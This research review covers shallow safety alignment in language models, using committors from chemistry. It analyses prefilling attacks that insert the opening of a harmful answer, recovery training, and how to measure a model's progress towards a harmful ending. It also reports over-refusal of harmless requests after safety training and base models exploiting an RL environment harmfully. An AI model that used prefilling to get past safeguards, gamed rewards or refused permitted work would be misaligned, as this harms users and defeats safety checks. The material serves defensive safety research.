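The risk in ordinary use depends on both how likely the model is to reach a prefix and what happens afterwards. As in the two-branch example, q before the first token is the average of q over the possible prefixes, weighted by how often the model writes each. A prefilling test leaves out these weights. It measures q for a few chosen prefixes and usually counts them equally.

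Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0, yet be certain to complete the answer if someone supplied that token. The model would never produce the answer in ordinary use but would produce it every time in a prefilling test.

Now suppose the complying opening has a probability of 0.001 and q is 0.95 after it. These replies contribute 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095 to the overall risk. If q is 0.0001 after every other opening, the rest contribute about 0.0001, and the total is 0.00105. A prefilling test would report 95%, while an ordinary test would find about one harmful answer in 950. The table shows how the two results respond to different changes:

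| Case | Probability of complying opening | q after that opening | Prefilling result | q before the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 0.95 | 95% | 0.00105 |
| Opening becomes rarer | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0002 |
| Model learns to recover | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.00015 |
| Opening becomes more common | 0.02 | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0191 |

The prefilling result stays at 95% however likely the model is to write the opening itself, but the overall risk varies about a hundredfold with that probability. Learning to recover after the opening reduces the overall risk about as much as making the opening ten times rarer, but a prefilling test detects only the improvement in recovery.

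An overall risk of 0.00105 is not negligible, because if users send a million such requests a day, the complying opening alone leads to about 950 harmful answers. The probability of that opening is also not fixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that rewording a request, even without intending to provoke the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

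Averages over requests can hide this variation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calculates the risk of deploying a model from a separate probability for each request it will receive, and notes that the largest probabilities often account for much of the risk. Suppose 999 requests each give the complying opening a probability of 0.00001 and one gives it 0.1. If q is the same for all 1,000 requests, that one accounts for about ten times as much expected harm as the others combined.

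The prefilling result of 95% is a direct measure of the risk when someone can write the start of the model's reply. People can do this with open-weight models on their own computers and with services that allow it. For other uses, the result shows what would happen if a reply began that way, which is rare, and how often that happens has to be measured separately.

The earlier limit r ≤ q/c restricts how often a model can reach such prefixes. Coalson and Hong's Llama3-8B gave no harmful answers to 200 requests. If those answers were ordinary samples, the 95% confidence interval for the model's average q at the start extends to about 0.018. At that upper end, the model could reach a prefix with q of 0.8 or more in at most 2.3% of replies.

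Ordinary risk depends on the probability that a model begins to comply in any wording, because each exact wording is extremely unlikely. If a model gives each of 40 inserted tokens a probability of 0.3, it would write that exact text about once in 10²¹ replies, but it could begin to comply in other words far more often. A prefilled text therefore helps estimate ordinary risk only to the extent that q is similar after those other openings.

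### Text that the model did not write

Prefilling can measure q correctly for the inserted text, as long as the prompt, formatting and any hidden reasoning are the same as in ordinary use. But the model's own complying openings may not lead to the same result. A similar assumption of equivalence failed in Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments, where off-policy sentences had much smaller effects than on-policy ones.

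Models respond differently to their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token probabilities, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token. In models that had been through post-training (the stage that turns a base model into an assistant), entropy was three to four times lower on text they had written themselves. When five models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 harmless prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. A base model showed almost no such difference.

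The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, so results from inserted text may carry over better in small models than in large ones. G. and Lindsey also found that post-trained models had largely settled on the topic of an open-ended answer before writing its first token, and that inserting an opening on another topic raised the entropy. Inserting a complying opening where the model would have refused may also raise entropy. Higher entropy could make both a return to refusal and an unusual harmful continuation more likely, so it does not by itself show whether q goes up or down.

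Some models can also detect inserted text, or reject it without detecting it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) studied this with harmless questions about preferences, such as which of two kinds of game a model would choose, because a model might reject harmful text simply for being harmful. They kept only questions that the model had answered consistently across seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice.

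When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never flagged its own text as foreign. With more thorough questioning, it identified up to 95% of the texts inserted as reasoning. When the text appeared as reasoning, the model moved away from the position it expressed in 48.6% of cases. Across models, detection and this kind of resistance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08), so a model that does not report an insertion may still react to it. An unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected resistance.

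If the same happens with harmful requests, the model would abandon someone else's complying opening more readily than its own, so prefilling could underestimate q for openings the model writes itself. Prefilling could also overestimate q, because researchers often take prefixes from models that comply without hesitation, whereas a safety-trained model's own rare attempts to comply may be more hesitant and easier to abandon.

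Wang and colleagues faced this difficulty when they inserted records of seriously harmful behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written 88% of them, but the researchers could not measure how often it would wrongly deny its own text, because it so rarely produces such records.

A direct comparison is possible for models that produce harmful answers more often, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers could search large sets of ordinary samples, like those in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, for openings that comply with the request, including ones that later led to safe answers. They could then sample new continuations from each opening and compare them with continuations from inserted openings of the same length. Both sets of openings would have to cover the same requests.

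Existing experiments offer only indirect evidence. In one, the model wrote all of its own text, but researchers varied the sampling settings so that it sometimes chose less likely tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers in 54.9% of cases on one set of requests and 84.3% on another. After recovery training, the rates were 11.3% and 1.0%, even though the training used inserted text rather than text the model wrote itself. However, half of the training cases placed the refusal at the start, so the training may have made the model less likely to start complying, as well as more likely to recover when it did.

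Recovery training had mixed results on prompts designed to provoke compliance. In these tests, too, the model writes its whole reply. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-2 complied with 12.0% of such prompts after recovery training, compared with 47.0% for the original model. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate fell only from 76.5% to 62.5%, although the training had greatly increased its refusals after inserted text.

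Fine-tuning experiments give stronger evidence that the first tokens of a model's own replies matter. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Within six training steps, the harmful share of its replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its next-token probabilities changed most at the start of the reply. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. The penalty was strong for the first five tokens and much weaker afterwards. The harmful share reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For a Gemma model, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Most of the protection probably came from keeping the openings close to the original model's, though the weaker penalty on later tokens may explain part of the difference.

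## Why does safety training act mainly on the first tokens?

Safety training most strongly affects the tokens that decide whether an answer will be harmful, and for many harmful requests those are the first few. Once a reply has opened with a refusal, later tokens seldom change how it ends, so there is little left to correct. A reply that opens by complying could still be corrected, but a model that has learned to refuse rarely writes one. Young proved a theorem about the first of these reasons. Other researchers have proposed different mechanisms, and which one is right affects how one would train a model to stop complying partway through a reply.

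### The training signal at each position

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its token probabilities. Training changes them in small steps. At each step, the training algorithm estimates the gradient, which is the rate at which the overall probability of harm changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Young splits this gradient into one contribution per token position. With a yes-or-no judge, the contribution of position t is

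G(t) = E[Cov(q(prefix + v), ∇ log P(v | prefix))]

Here v is the token at position t, and E averages over the prefixes the model writes before it. The second quantity inside the covariance is the score function, the rate at which the log-probability of v changes with each parameter. The covariance is large when the tokens that a parameter makes more likely also make harm more likely.

The proof relies on the martingale property, the fact that q has no drift:

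1. A standard identity expresses the gradient of average harm as an average over completions: the verdict, times the gradient of the completion's log-probability.
2. That second factor is the sum of the scores of all the tokens. The verdict is also a sum, made up of q before the first token and every later change in q.
3. Multiplying the two sums pairs each change in q with each score. If the change comes before the token, it is already fixed when the model picks the token. Scores average zero, because raising some probabilities must lower others, so the pair contributes nothing.
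4. If the change comes after the token, the score is already fixed, and the later change averages zero because q has no drift.
5. Only the pairs at the same position remain, and their average is the covariance.

Past the harm horizon, no token changes q. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so G(t) is zero at these positions. Where tokens still change q slightly, the squared size of G(t) is at most the harm information I(t) times a constant that reflects how strongly the parameters influence the token probabilities. If I(t) is 100 times smaller, the upper limit on the size of G(t) is 10 times smaller.

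RLHF penalizes a model for diverging from the starting model. At positions in the answer where the harm score gives no signal, this penalty keeps the predictions the same as the starting model's. That would explain why Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained and base models differ most at the start of an answer.

That last step assumes each position has its own parameters. In a real model all positions share them, so training the opening also shifts later predictions. Young predicts that these side effects will change the wording of later text without making a return to safety more likely. A large divergence from the base model late in a response is therefore weak evidence of deep alignment. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that trains reasoning models on rewards a program can check. It reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to harmful requests and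 low on general ones. Showing that the model also returns to safety more often would take a separate measurement.

### Settled text and rarely written text

The signal at a late position can be weak because the verdict is settled, or because the model hardly ever writes the prefixes where it is still open. The two-branch example separates these cases. Suppose that after the complying opening the model makes one more choice: with probability 0.10 it turns back and ends safely, and with probability 0.90 it carries on and ends harmfully. The table gives the signal at each choice, measured as the rate at which q at the start changes with the log-odds of that choice. (The log-odds of a probability p, written logit p, are ln(p / (1 − p)).)

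| Probability of complying opening | Signal at the opening | Signal at the later choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.189 | 0.063 |
| 0.02 | 0.0176 | 0.0018 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.000009 |

The outcome depends entirely on the later choice, so it is not settled before then. But the training signal for that choice is weaker from the start, and it fades as complying openings become rarer. Training can therefore teach the model to refuse at the start, then run out of signal before teaching it to turn back once it has begun to comply.

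Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal result of the standard objective and not a failure of training. This holds for text whose verdict is settled, but not for the later choice in the example. If training could reach the exact optimum, it would multiply the probability of every harmful completion by e^(−λ), where λ is the weight on harm, and rescale the rest. At any prefix this gives

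logit q(trained) = logit q(base) − λ

With λ = 5, a complying opening with q = 0.90 in the base model would have q = 0.06 after training. The ideal model would rarely write such openings, but it would turn back from most of them if it did. If a real model fails to turn back even though the base model gave a safe ending enough probability, the cause must be how training approaches the optimum, such as how rarely it samples those prefixes.

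*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) gives some support to the point about sampling. It used reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs, in an environment that models could exploit in harmful ways. Two base models learned to exploit it, while safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all. The paper's explanation is that training can only reinforce behaviour the model already produces, and safety training had made the harmful behaviour rare. The same limit would apply to recoveries from harmful openings. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, whose early safety training used only harmless reasoning traces and so gave them no practice at leaving unsafe ones.

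The theorem also covers only training that scores whole completions sampled from the model. Fine-tuning on written refusals rewards every token of the refusal, whether or not it affects the verdict. Recovery training supplies the rare prefixes directly. A reward can also depend on intermediate text, as in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which rewarded a model for recognising harmful intent early in its reasoning instead of for a safe final answer. This raised a measure of safety awareness after inserted text from 57.8 to 71.6, but lowered the safety of the final answers from 99.4 to 93.3.

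### Predictable tokens teach little

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute shallow alignment to autoregressive consistency rather than to the verdict. Autoregressive consistency is their term for language models' tendency to continue text in the way it began. After the first words of a refusal, even a base model can predict much of the rest, so a model learns little about the later tokens from a training example that contains the whole refusal.

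Fine-tuning on written text pushes up a token with probability p in proportion to 1 − p. A first token with p = 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, while a later one with p = 0.99 gets 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives every token after some position a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient from each of those tokens is at most of order √ε. They extend this to many small training steps, which keep the late tokens predictable. The proof covers both DPO and fine-tuning on refusals.

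Real text meets the condition only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured token probabilities in two Llama base models, using the refusals and harmful answers from Qi and colleagues' recovery training. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off, but Lyu and colleagues count values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, and that is well short of near-certainty. At ε = 0.5, the bound in the proof is no tighter than one that holds for any prediction. By the 1 − p rule, a token with p = 0.5 still gets more than half the push of one with p = 0.1. Predictability should therefore weaken the late gradients, but it seems unlikely to remove them.

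The two theories differ on a token that is hard to predict but has no bearing on harm, such as one that decides between two polite endings of a refusal. Training on a written refusal pushes the model towards the ending in the example, while training on a harm score pushes it towards neither.

### Long contexts and absorbing refusals

A third account concerns gradients. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that early tokens receive stronger signals for two reasons. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which the paper says dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

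The first reason is doubtful for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, because they pass every position through the same number of layers. Both reasons would apply to fine-tuning on any subject, so if they were the main cause, fine-tuning on harmless subjects should be just as concentrated on the first tokens. Bach and colleagues define a gradient size for each position but don't report measured values.

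To measure what safety training leaves behind, they counted "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. There were more of these after harmful prefixes than in ordinary answers: 45 against 30 early in the reply, and 35 against 25 later. Most were punctuation and formatting. The comparison used a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

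When Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured during generation, the share of harmful answers after a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The penalty was proportional to the difference between the base and safety-trained models, so the safety-trained model still carried some usable safety information after the opening, but training had left it too weak to change the outcome. The intervention also moved the model much further from the base model (a divergence of 6 to 10, up from about 0.5 to 1.8) and lowered its score on ToxiGen, a test for recognising toxic text, from 53.3 to 48.6.

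*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* examines how deep in an answer training should place a refusal. The published version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), defines safety depth as the output position chosen for the model's refusal. The paper models permanent refusals as absorbing states of a Markov chain, and training as a matrix that repeatedly raises the probability of staying in a refusal and lowers the probability of leaving. The main theorem gives a number of steps after which the probability of leaving should be below a tolerance δ.

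In the paper's example, a refusal initially lasts from one step to the next with probability 0.7. For δ = 0.01, the formula gives 65 training steps. But the update rule, applied literally, pushes the probability above 1 at the sixth step, so the simulations have to rescale it. In a simulated chain with four states, the chance of leaving the refusal fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01. This simulation checks the chain's arithmetic but provides little evidence about language models, since the theory assumes the effect of training that the other accounts try to explain.

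The paper also tested small language models. For Gemma 2B, the average safety score was 0.35 without alignment, 0.42 with refusals at the start of training examples, 0.46 with recovery examples, and 0.61 with the order of phrases rotated so that refusals appeared in many positions. These scores came from a model with only a billion parameters, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

| Account | Why later tokens change little | Evidence reported |
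|---|---|---|
| Young | They no longer affect the verdict | Proof only |
| Lyu and colleagues | The base model already predicts them | Proof, token probabilities, training experiments |
| Bach and colleagues | Gradients weaken over long contexts | Divergence by position, interventions |
| *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* | Not explained; training strengthens refusals at chosen positions | Simulated chain, small models |

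Under all four explanations, placing refusals or penalties later in the text should help, so the success of such training does not show which one is right. A direct test would measure the gradient at every position during training, then compare tokens that are equally predictable but differ in their effect on q.

### Rewarding a return from any position

Young's remedy is a recovery penalty. It uses a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", and a collection of harmful prefixes. At each position in those prefixes, the objective penalizes the probability that the next token is not a recovery token. This creates a training signal even at positions where the earlier tokens have already determined whether the completion is harmful.

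Let p₀ be the base model's probability of a recovery token after some prefix, and β the strength of the penalty there. Past the harm horizon, the best balance between the penalty and staying close to the base model gives a recovery probability of

p* = σ(logit p₀ + β)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The penalty simply adds β to the log-odds. For p₀ = 0.01, the log-odds are −4.60, and β = 3 raises them to −1.60, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.17. The cost is the resulting KL divergence from the base model at that prefix:

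| p₀ | β | Recovery probability p* | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.60 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.97 | 4.3 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.50 | 6.2 |

A probability of 0.17 makes a recovery token likely over several tokens, because the model gets a new chance at each one. If it stayed at 0.17 for ten tokens, the model would write at least one recovery token about 84% of the time, compared with 10% at the original 0.01. The last two rows cover positions deep inside a harmful answer, where the base model may give recovery tokens almost no probability and only a very strong penalty makes a difference. Young also allows β to shrink with position. If β starts at 3 and falls by 5% per token, it is only 0.24 at token 50, and p* is back to 0.013.

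The formula describes a token, but safety depends on what follows it. Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which can begin a refusal or another sentence of the harmful answer. The penalty lowers q only if the completion ends safely after such a token.

### What recovery costs, and where it works

The KL divergence occurs at prefixes that the model rarely writes. A divergence of 0.33 at a prefix that occurs once in 10,000 replies adds only 0.000033 to the average KL per reply. Young notes that this rarity also strengthens the penalty. If the training data contains a prefix 1,000 times as often as the model writes it, a nominal β of 0.003 acts like a β of 3.

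The larger risk to ordinary behaviour is that, because parameters are shared, a model that learns to break off harmful answers may also break off harmless ones that resemble them. Young adds that stopping midway can be worse than finishing an answer and giving context. The recovery training by Qi and colleagues lowered scores on general tests only slightly, but those tests do not measure needless refusals.

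How far recovery spreads beyond the training prefixes is an empirical matter, and Lyu and colleagues tested one aspect of it. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, then placed harmful text either at the start of its reply or after part of a refusal. The table gives the share of continuations that contained no refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens:

| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Within a refusal, 25 | Within a refusal, 100 |
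|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from within a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

For the last row, training compared 32 positions in each refusal and used the one where the model most favoured continuing the harmful text. This greatly improved recovery within refusals and left recovery at the start about the same. With Gemma-2-9B, however, this training did worse at the start than ordinary recovery training (29.2% against 22.6% at 100 tokens). Recovery seems to generalise only partly, so the choice of prefixes in Young's penalty would matter a great deal.

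These figures also show that a model can abandon a refusal once someone else can add text to it. They do not measure how often a model does so by itself, and a missing refusal phrase is only a rough sign of harm.

### Keeping the decision early but making it explicit

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short stretch of text decides the outcome and try to control that text rather than spread safety over the whole answer. Their model first writes a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. They designed it for conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several turns.

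Reinforcement learning rewards the decision in the last turn. Each training conversation grew from a request already known to be harmful or harmless, so a program can check the decision without judging the reply. The only other condition is that the reply must not be empty. The table shows the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn conversations, and the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest, a test made of requests that merely look harmful:

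| Version | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Needless refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Qwen3-8B | Needless refusals, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Instructions only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| After training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |

General abilities hardly changed, but needless refusals at least doubled on one test. On a second test of harmless requests, refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which is hard to reconcile with both models refusing more than half of the harmless requests in that second test.

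The decision line works much like a commitment jump. In the untrained Llama model with these instructions, the judge marked about two thirds of replies as harmful after a sampled "comply" decision and almost none after "refuse". Ma and colleagues also replaced the assessment and decision in 104 harmful conversations. Forcing a refusal made even the untrained models completely safe. Forcing compliance made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones.

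Training made the replies safer even after a forced decision to comply, and this second result is hard to explain with a simple reading of Young's theorem. Apart from a check for an empty reply, the reward is fixed once the decision is written, so the reply receives almost no direct training signal. A likely explanation is that the decision and the reply depend on shared parameters. If so, training the decision can also make the reply safer as a side effect.

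Ma and colleagues also report that the trained and untrained models diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterwards. But they measured this on the original model's replies, which contain no assessment or decision, and marked where the decision usually falls in the new format. The forced decisions are therefore better evidence that the decision controls the reply.

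The protection still has limited depth. When Ma and colleagues inserted the beginning of a harmful answer after a forced refusal, a few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. As the inserted text grew longer, the trained Llama model lost its safety more gradually, while the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version.

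## What makes a good measure of progress towards a harmful outcome?

Measuring q at a single prefix with 50 continuations of 250 tokens each requires generating 12,500 tokens. That is practical for a research project but takes too much computation for a system that has to decide after every token whether an answer may continue. Such a system needs a proxy for q that it can calculate from the prefix itself with little computation. Possible proxies, which chemists would call candidate reaction coordinates, include the number of tokens written so far, a judge's harm score for the unfinished text, and summaries of the model's internal activations.

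A stand-in can use a different scale from q, but prefixes with the same value must have nearly the same q. For example, if a value of 7 always goes with a q of about 0.2, and a value of 12 with a q of about 0.9, a short table converts one into the other. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024) gives the strict form of the requirement for molecules, where the true reaction coordinates are the few quantities that fully determine the committor.

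Neither the length of the text so far nor a harm score for it is a good measure of progress. Length is a poor guide to q because a refusal and a harmful answer can both be 50 tokens long. A harm score does better late in an answer, but in the invented nine-sentence answer it would stay near zero through sentence 6, while q rises from 0.02 to 0.96.

### The histogram test

Chemists check a coordinate with the committor histogram test. For text, the steps would be:

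1. Compute the coordinate for many prefixes of ordinary completions, and find the value at which q averages about 1/2.
2. Collect a few hundred prefixes with that value, at most one from each completion so that they are independent.
3. Sample N continuations from each prefix and calculate the share that end harmfully.
4. Plot these shares as a histogram.

If the coordinate determines q, the histogram has one narrow peak at 1/2. Two peaks near 0 and 1 mean that the coordinate fails to distinguish prefixes already committed to harm from those already committed to safety. *Pathways to self-organization* (2016) treats two peaks as a sign that the coordinate leaves out another important quantity. A researcher can look for that quantity by comparing the prefixes in the two peaks.

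An average committor value of 1/2 does not by itself show that a measure is good. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* points out that values spread evenly from 0 to 1 also average 1/2.

The width of the histogram needs a correction, because the estimates would differ by chance even if every prefix had the same q. Leitold, Mundy and colleagues (2020), in *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction*, give the formula

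σ = √(σ_H² − μ(1 − μ)/N)

where μ and σ_H are the mean and standard deviation of the histogram, and σ is the standard deviation of the true values. (The formula is approximate, but the error is small unless N is.) Suppose 200 prefixes with 50 continuations each give a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Chance accounts for 0.25/50 = 0.005 of the variance, which leaves σ = √(0.0064 − 0.005), or about 0.04. Most of the prefixes then have a true q between about 0.42 and 0.58, and the coordinate passes. If half of the prefixes instead have a q of 0.05 and half 0.95, the mean is still 0.50, but σ is 0.45 and the coordinate fails.

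With few continuations per prefix, good and bad coordinates look much more alike. The table gives the standard deviation of the histogram to expect in three cases:

| True values of q | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The test can be very sensitive. *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting* (2024) applied it to a simple model system, running 100 trajectories from each of 1,000 configurations. The right coordinate gave a single peak at 0.5, but rotating it by only 3° gave two peaks, near 0 and 1.

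A single peak in the wrong place is a different kind of failure. *Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps* (2021) compared two ways of calculating a committor, using configurations to which each method assigned 0.5. The measured committors peaked at 0.5 for one method and at 0.75 for the other, so the second method did not calculate the committor correctly. A coordinate that isn't meant to equal the committor could still be useful after relabelling if it had a narrow peak at 0.75.

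If q jumps over the middle, as in the two-branch example, no coordinate can produce a histogram that peaks at 1/2. Even some molecules spend little time near 1/2. This is probably why the histogram in *Folding mechanism of a polymer chain with short-range attractions* (2015) had a dip there. Optimising the coordinate reduced the histogram's standard deviation only from 0.29 to 0.25.

The remedy is to test other values too. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020) explains that with a good coordinate, the distribution of q has one sharp peak at every value. In the two-branch example, the yes-or-no coordinate "the reply has begun to comply" passes this test, with q = 0.90 for yes and q = 0.001 for no. Length fails because one-token prefixes include both some that have begun to comply and some that have not.

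A weak judge can hide a failure by bringing separate peaks closer together. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, peaks at 0.05 and 0.95 would appear at about 0.02 and 0.17 and could easily merge into one.

### Choosing among candidate variables

The histogram test takes thousands of continuations for each coordinate, so chemists first narrow the field. A common method is likelihood maximisation, which Baron Peters and Bernhardt Trout developed for this purpose. It starts from many configurations and records only whether a trajectory from each one reached A or B. It then assumes that q follows an S-shaped curve p(r) along the candidate coordinate r, and asks how probable the observed outcomes would be if that were true. For text, the logarithm of that probability is

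ln L = Σ ln p(r) over harmful endings + Σ ln(1 − p(r)) over safe endings

The coordinate with the highest ln L fits best. Suppose 100 prefixes get one continuation each, and half of the continuations end harmfully. A useless coordinate predicts a q of 0.5 for every prefix, so ln L = 100 × ln 0.5, or −69. A better one predicts a q of 0.9 for 50 prefixes and 0.1 for the other 50. If 45 continuations in the first group and 5 in the second end harmfully, its ln L is 90 × ln 0.9 + 10 × ln 0.1, or −33. One continuation per prefix is enough because the method fits a pattern across prefixes and does not need an accurate q for any one of them.

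In *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism*, Minh and Sarupria (2026) used the method to study how salt crystals start to form in water. They sampled 31,048 trajectories, of which 3,992 produced a crystal. At all three concentrations they tested, the best coordinate was the size of the largest crystalline cluster multiplied by a measure of how well ordered it was, and this coordinate passed the histogram test. The route to a crystal still varied, with large disordered clumps of ions more often forming first at higher concentrations. A good coordinate for text could likewise show how close an answer is to a harmful ending without showing how it got there.

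A researcher working with text would need to list candidate variables, such as the harm score so far, the probability that the next word is a refusal word, and whether the reply has agreed to the request. The method can only select from these variables and their combinations. It also requires prefixes from which both harmful and safe endings occur reasonably often. If nearly every continuation ends safely, predicting a q near zero everywhere fits the data almost as well as a good coordinate.

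### Learning q from outcomes

A neural network can combine many candidates without anyone choosing the form of the combination. Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026) review this approach in *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis*. For alanine dipeptide, they trained a network to predict measured committor values from the sines and cosines of 45 angles. Their training objective generalises the likelihood above, so it accepts fractions such as 0.3 as well as single outcomes. They then used standard explanation methods to rank the angles by their influence on the prediction.

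*Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (2026) describes AIMMD, a method that learns the committor from trajectory outcomes and uses its current estimate to choose new starting points where the committor is near 1/2. The usual procedure runs two trajectories from each point and reverses one in time. The joined trajectories connect A and B with probability 2q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1/2. A language model cannot sample backwards from a prefix, so text has no equivalent of the reversed trajectory. Prefixes with a committor near 1/2 would still be informative starting points, because their outcomes are the hardest to predict.

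*A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* applied AIMMD to retinal, a molecule that twists around one of its double bonds. The committor q for this reaction is almost a step function, so a network could score well by learning only where the step is. The researchers therefore trained the network to predict the log-odds of q, which keep changing where q itself is nearly flat. Across 442 structures, its predictions agreed closely with direct measurements for q between 0.02 and 0.98. Beyond that range, too few trajectories reached the rarer state for a precise comparison.

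For harmful requests, values of q below 0.02 matter most, since a safety-trained model usually starts there. A network that estimates q for text would therefore need training data with many continuations from low-q prefixes, including some of the rare harmful ones. It could take the model's activations as input, as the supervised safety probes in the next section do. Its estimates would apply only to the sampling settings used in training. *All Paths All at Once* (2026) notes a similar limit in chemistry, where a committor learned from a Monte Carlo simulation describes that simulation's random moves, not Newtonian motion.

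### Why the variational principle does not transfer

Among functions that equal 0 in state A and 1 in state B, q has the smallest average squared gradient. Kang and colleagues use this variational principle to find q, which requires no outcomes. The minimum can also be used to rank variables, because adding a relevant variable lowers it and adding an irrelevant one hardly does. For alanine dipeptide, 45 distances between atoms gave a minimum of 1.1 (in arbitrary units). The distances that mattered most led Kang and colleagues to a single quantity, the position of one oxygen atom relative to a plane through three other atoms, which gave a minimum of 1.2 on its own.

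*Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* (Petersen, Lichtinger and Covino, 2026) removes the requirement that trial functions equal 0 and 1 in the two states, which is hard to satisfy with many variables. The method still assumes reversible motion and an equilibrium distribution, so it cannot be applied to text either.

Another version, which *From Atoms to Dynamics* (2025) uses, minimises the average squared change in q over a short time. It avoids gradients and is easy to define for text as the average squared change from token to token, but minimising this gives the wrong answer. In the two-branch example, suppose the opening is one step, the rest of the reply is another, and the final value must match the verdict. Minimisation then gives the complying opening a value of 0.46, halfway between 0.019 and 0.90, although its true q is 0.90.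 The total squared change is lower for this wrong answer (0.0107) than for the true q (0.0186).

The error arises because the loss pulls each prefix's value towards the value before it as well as the values after it. This is not a problem for a molecule at equilibrium, because its motion looks the same forwards and backwards in time. Text is generated only forwards, so a valid objective must use only what comes after a prefix. One option is to predict the final verdict directly. Another is temporal-difference learning, which moves each prefix's value towards the next prefix's value while holding the latter fixed.

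### Turning a network into a formula

A network may predict q well without showing what its prediction depends on. The retinal study addressed this in two steps. The researchers replaced each input in turn with random numbers and measured how much the predictions worsened. Only four angles mattered noticeably, all describing the twist around the same bond. A search program then built formulas from these four angles and kept the most accurate one at each level of complexity. The simplest was

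ln(q/(1 − q)) = 6.22 × cos θ₄

The best two-angle formula placed q = 1/2 correctly, but suggested that the molecule twists smoothly from one shape to the other. In the simulations, the angles moved in stages, and only a four-angle formula reproduced this. Because it lowered the prediction error by only about 8%, *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* warns against judging a formula by prediction error alone.

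A formula for text could fail in the same way, by fitting the many prefixes that are already committed and missing the few where q changes. Its inputs would also need readable meanings. An angle has one, but a language model's activations are thousands of unnamed numbers. A researcher could start with features that people can check, such as whether the reply contains an agreement to help or the start of instructions, and measure how much of the network's accuracy they recover.

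### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling is the most direct use so far of a reaction coordinate for harmful text. Liu and colleagues adapted it in October 2026 from a method that Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced in 1996 for simulating how proteins bind. Its purpose is to estimate q before the first token when harmful completions are rare. It works as follows:

1. Start N replies to the same prompt, each with weight 1/N.
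2. Extend every reply by some number of tokens, sampling from the unaltered model.
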